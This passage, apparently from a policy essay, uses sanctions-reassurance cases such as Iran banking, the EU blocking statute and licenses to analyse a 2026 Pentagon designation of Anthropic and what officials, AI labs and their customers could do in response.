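Officials can also try to bring firms back by reassuring them directly. The best-known attempt followed the nuclear deal with Iran. In January 2016 the United States lifted its secondary sanctions on most foreign business with Iran, but large European banks stayed away. In May, Secretary of State John Kerry met a group of them in London. He told them that they could do legitimate business with Iran, and that nobody would hold them to some undefined standard if they made their normal checks.

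HSBC refused almost immediately. Its chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, had earlier led the US Treasury's campaign to cut Iran off from banks. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing new business with Iran, and that Washington was asking foreign banks to do what American banks were still not allowed to do. Other large banks with past US penalties also stayed out.

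The banks' caution was reasonable. Kerry ran the State Department, which does not prosecute banks. He could not speak for the Justice Department, for New York's financial regulator, which had punished BNP Paribas separately, or for the next president. Any of them could act against a bank that had relied on his word.

The reassurance had some effect. Trade between the European Union and Iran grew from less than €8 billion in 2015 to about €21 billion in 2017, mostly because Europe could buy Iranian oil again. Some smaller banks also returned, such as Austria's Oberbank, which signed a financing agreement with Iranian banks in September 2017. Oberbank had less US business to lose than HSBC, so its return fits the model.

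Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Oberbank withdrew from Iran a month later. Firms had 90 or 180 days to wind down their business. Companies that had trusted the deal therefore lost their investments, but the US government did not set out to punish them for trade that had been legal at the time.

### The EU blocking statute

The European Union used a law to try to keep its companies in Iran. In August 2018 it extended a 1996 regulation, the blocking statute, to the sanctions the United States was reimposing on Iran. The statute forbids European companies from obeying the listed sanctions without permission from the European Commission. It also lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause and stops European courts from enforcing American penalties.

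Most large companies left anyway. The French oil company Total had said in May that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, and that it would stay in an Iranian gas project only if Washington gave it a specific waiver. It did not get one. Even the European Investment Bank, which EU member states own, would not lend in Iran because it feared losing access to American investors. EU trade with Iran fell to around €5 billion in 2019.

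The EU's blocking statute penalized companies for leaving Iran under American pressure, but the penalty was too weak to stop them. A company that broke the statute risked a fine at home, which national authorities rarely imposed, while ignoring the American threat risked losing access to the dollar. To keep Total in Iran, the EU would have needed a penalty about as frightening as the American one, and Total would then have faced severe punishment whichever government it obeyed.

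A European case shows how hard it is to forbid firms to leave. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, without giving a reason. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that a company may normally end a contract without explanation, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying the American sanctions, it must prove otherwise. Courts must also consider how much the company would lose by keeping the contract.

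Shifting the burden of proof is a clever way to deal with partners who leave without saying why. But it would suit an AI lab's customers badly, because few people would want a court to question, for example, a hospital about why it had changed its chatbot.

European governments also set up a payment channel, INSTEX, so that companies could trade with Iran without sending money across borders. It began in 2019, completed only one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

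### Licenses and comfort letters

A license gives a firm more than a speech does, because it is written permission to do something specific. In autumn 2016 the US Treasury licensed Airbus to sell airliners to Iran, which required US approval because the planes contained American parts. The license persuaded Airbus, a large company with a great deal of American business, to sign a contract for about 100 planes, whereas Kerry's assurances had failed to persuade HSBC to do business with Iran. But only three planes had arrived when the United States, under a new president, withdrew from the nuclear deal and revoked the license, which stopped the rest of the order.

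A comfort letter, in which a regulator states that it does not intend to punish a described activity, is weaker than a license. In October 2019 the US Treasury offered foreign banks written confirmation that it would not sanction them for handling food and medicine for Iran, if they sent it detailed monthly reports. A Swiss channel tested a similar arrangement in January 2020 with a shipment of cancer and transplant drugs worth €2.3 million. The assurance was enough for the named banks and companies that took part, but the sum was tiny for a country of more than 80 million people, and the reports made each payment expensive.

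General licenses, which cover everyone who meets their conditions, have had mixed results. After the Taliban took Afghanistan in August 2021, the Treasury issued a series of them, first for aid and then for most ordinary commerce. Many banks still avoided Afghan payments, and in 2022 the United Nations flew roughly $1.8 billion into the country in cash. Fear of sanctions was only part of the reason. Afghanistan's central bank had also lost access to its reserves and most of its foreign connections.

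Banks that serve American marijuana businesses are a more encouraging example. These businesses are legal in many states but illegal under federal law. In February 2014 the Treasury's financial crime unit published guidance on how to serve them and which reports to file. About 100 banks and credit unions served these businesses by that August, and about 400 did by late 2017. Some of the growth came from more states legalizing the drug. The number kept rising even after January 2018, when the Justice Department withdrew its own related promise of restraint. The Treasury's guidance was still in place, and following it had kept banks out of trouble for years.

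These cases suggest that reassurance works best when it is written, describes the permitted dealings precisely and comes from the office that could punish the firm. It works even better when it names the firm. Officials find it hardest to make a believable promise about later years, and a record of not punishing firms that followed the rules seems to help with that more than any statement.

### What officials could do

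The Pentagon could publish one page on what the section 4713 designation does and does not cover, along with a single standard certificate limited to work under a named contract. It has already accepted most of the necessary limits in court, but contractors should not have to search a hearing transcript to find them.

The 2018 ban on equipment from Chinese companies such as Huawei, known as Section 889, is a good model. JD Supra's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* points out that it came with clear statutory text, standard contract clauses and deadlines. Contractors complained about its cost, but they knew what a violation looked like. The evidence that defining the scope in writing helps is fairly strong, because it includes the effect of vagueness on exports to Russia and the cloud companies' decision to keep selling Claude once they had read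 the formal letters. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), trade groups also complained about the designation's ambiguity and its "significant compliance burdens", although their members would gain from lighter rules.

A clear page would not stop an official from quietly passing over a contractor that uses Claude. The Pentagon could address that risk by binding itself. In March it refused to agree to a court order against enforcing Hegseth's post, even though its lawyer had said the post had no legal effect. Agreeing would have required little of the Pentagon and given contractors strong evidence that it would not enforce the post.

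Officials could also give a company notice before they name it in public. Section 4713 normally requires this, but Hegseth used the exception for urgent cases. Because partners that leave are slow to return, a later correction does not undo the damage from a mistaken public accusation. Private notice gives both sides time to find the mistake or settle before customers leave.

Nobody has measured how much difference notice makes, and giving notice has drawbacks. A hostile supplier could use 30 days' notice to steal data or plant a flaw. Notice can also become a threat, as Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February did. Limiting the urgent exception to cases with some evidence of intended harm would deal with the first problem, though Katsas reads the statute as not requiring such evidence.

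### What labs and customers could do

A lab can write its contracts so that a frightened customer suspends only part of its service. For example, a contract could let an aircraft manufacturer suspend Claude in the work that a binding order covers and keep its other subscriptions. If a court blocked the order, the suspended part would restart automatically. The customer would not have to decide to return, a decision that switching costs make unlikely.

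The evidence for such terms is mostly indirect. Some of Anthropic's customers asked about their rights to terminate, so contracts matter to them. The Icelandic payment company Valitor eventually had to pay about $10 million for unlawfully ending its contract with WikiLeaks' payment collector. But strict terms could also scare customers away at the start, since a defense contractor will not sign a contract that might stop it from obeying the Pentagon.

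Mayer Brown suggests that contractors record the costs if removing Claude delays a project or makes it more expensive, because they may be entitled to a higher price or more time from the government. This would help discourage excessive demands, because officials who have to pay for a removal have a reason to ask whether it is necessary.

A diverse customer base protects a lab more than any contract term does. Anthropic earned little from government and kept its largest distributors, while Paul Weiss depended on clients who needed federal approvals and settled within a week. Two cases are too few to prove this, but the theory and the research on banks both support it.

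A lab's risk depends less on how many customers it has than on what share of them the same official can threaten. A lab with 1,000 customers is in danger if 800 of them sell to the Pentagon, while a lab with 50 may be fairly safe if only five do. Labs could track this share as banks track how much they have lent to one industry. Selling abroad would lower it, although the export order of June 2026 showed that the US government can cut off foreign customers too.

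### Joint positions and antitrust law

Labs would be harder to pressure one at a time if they all kept the same red lines. A contractor that dropped one lab over its red lines would face the same ones at the next, so it would gain nothing by switching.

American antitrust law makes it risky for labs to agree to refuse the Pentagon's business until it accepts their terms. In 1983 about 100 Washington, D.C., lawyers who defended poor people accused of crimes agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city soon gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the lawyers had organized an illegal boycott, even though their low pay arguably harmed their clients and their customer was a government. The labs' refusal would be similar. They could argue that they wanted safety and not money, but competitors that jointly set their terms of sale should not count on a judge to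 accept the distinction.

However, competitors may lawfully petition the government together, such as by commenting on a draft rule, filing a brief or asking Congress for a statute. Each lab can also publish its own red lines and decide alone to keep them, even if it knows its rivals have similar ones.

Joint petitions have had mixed results. The GSA narrowed its draft contract clause after industry objected. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside groups filed briefs for Anthropic, including trade associations, former military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google, and only one filed for the government, but the government won. Courts have to apply statutes as Congress wrote them, so labs that want protection from the September ruling may do better to ask Congress to amend section 4713 to require hostile intent. Many companies outside AI would have a reason to support that change, because it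 would help any supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.
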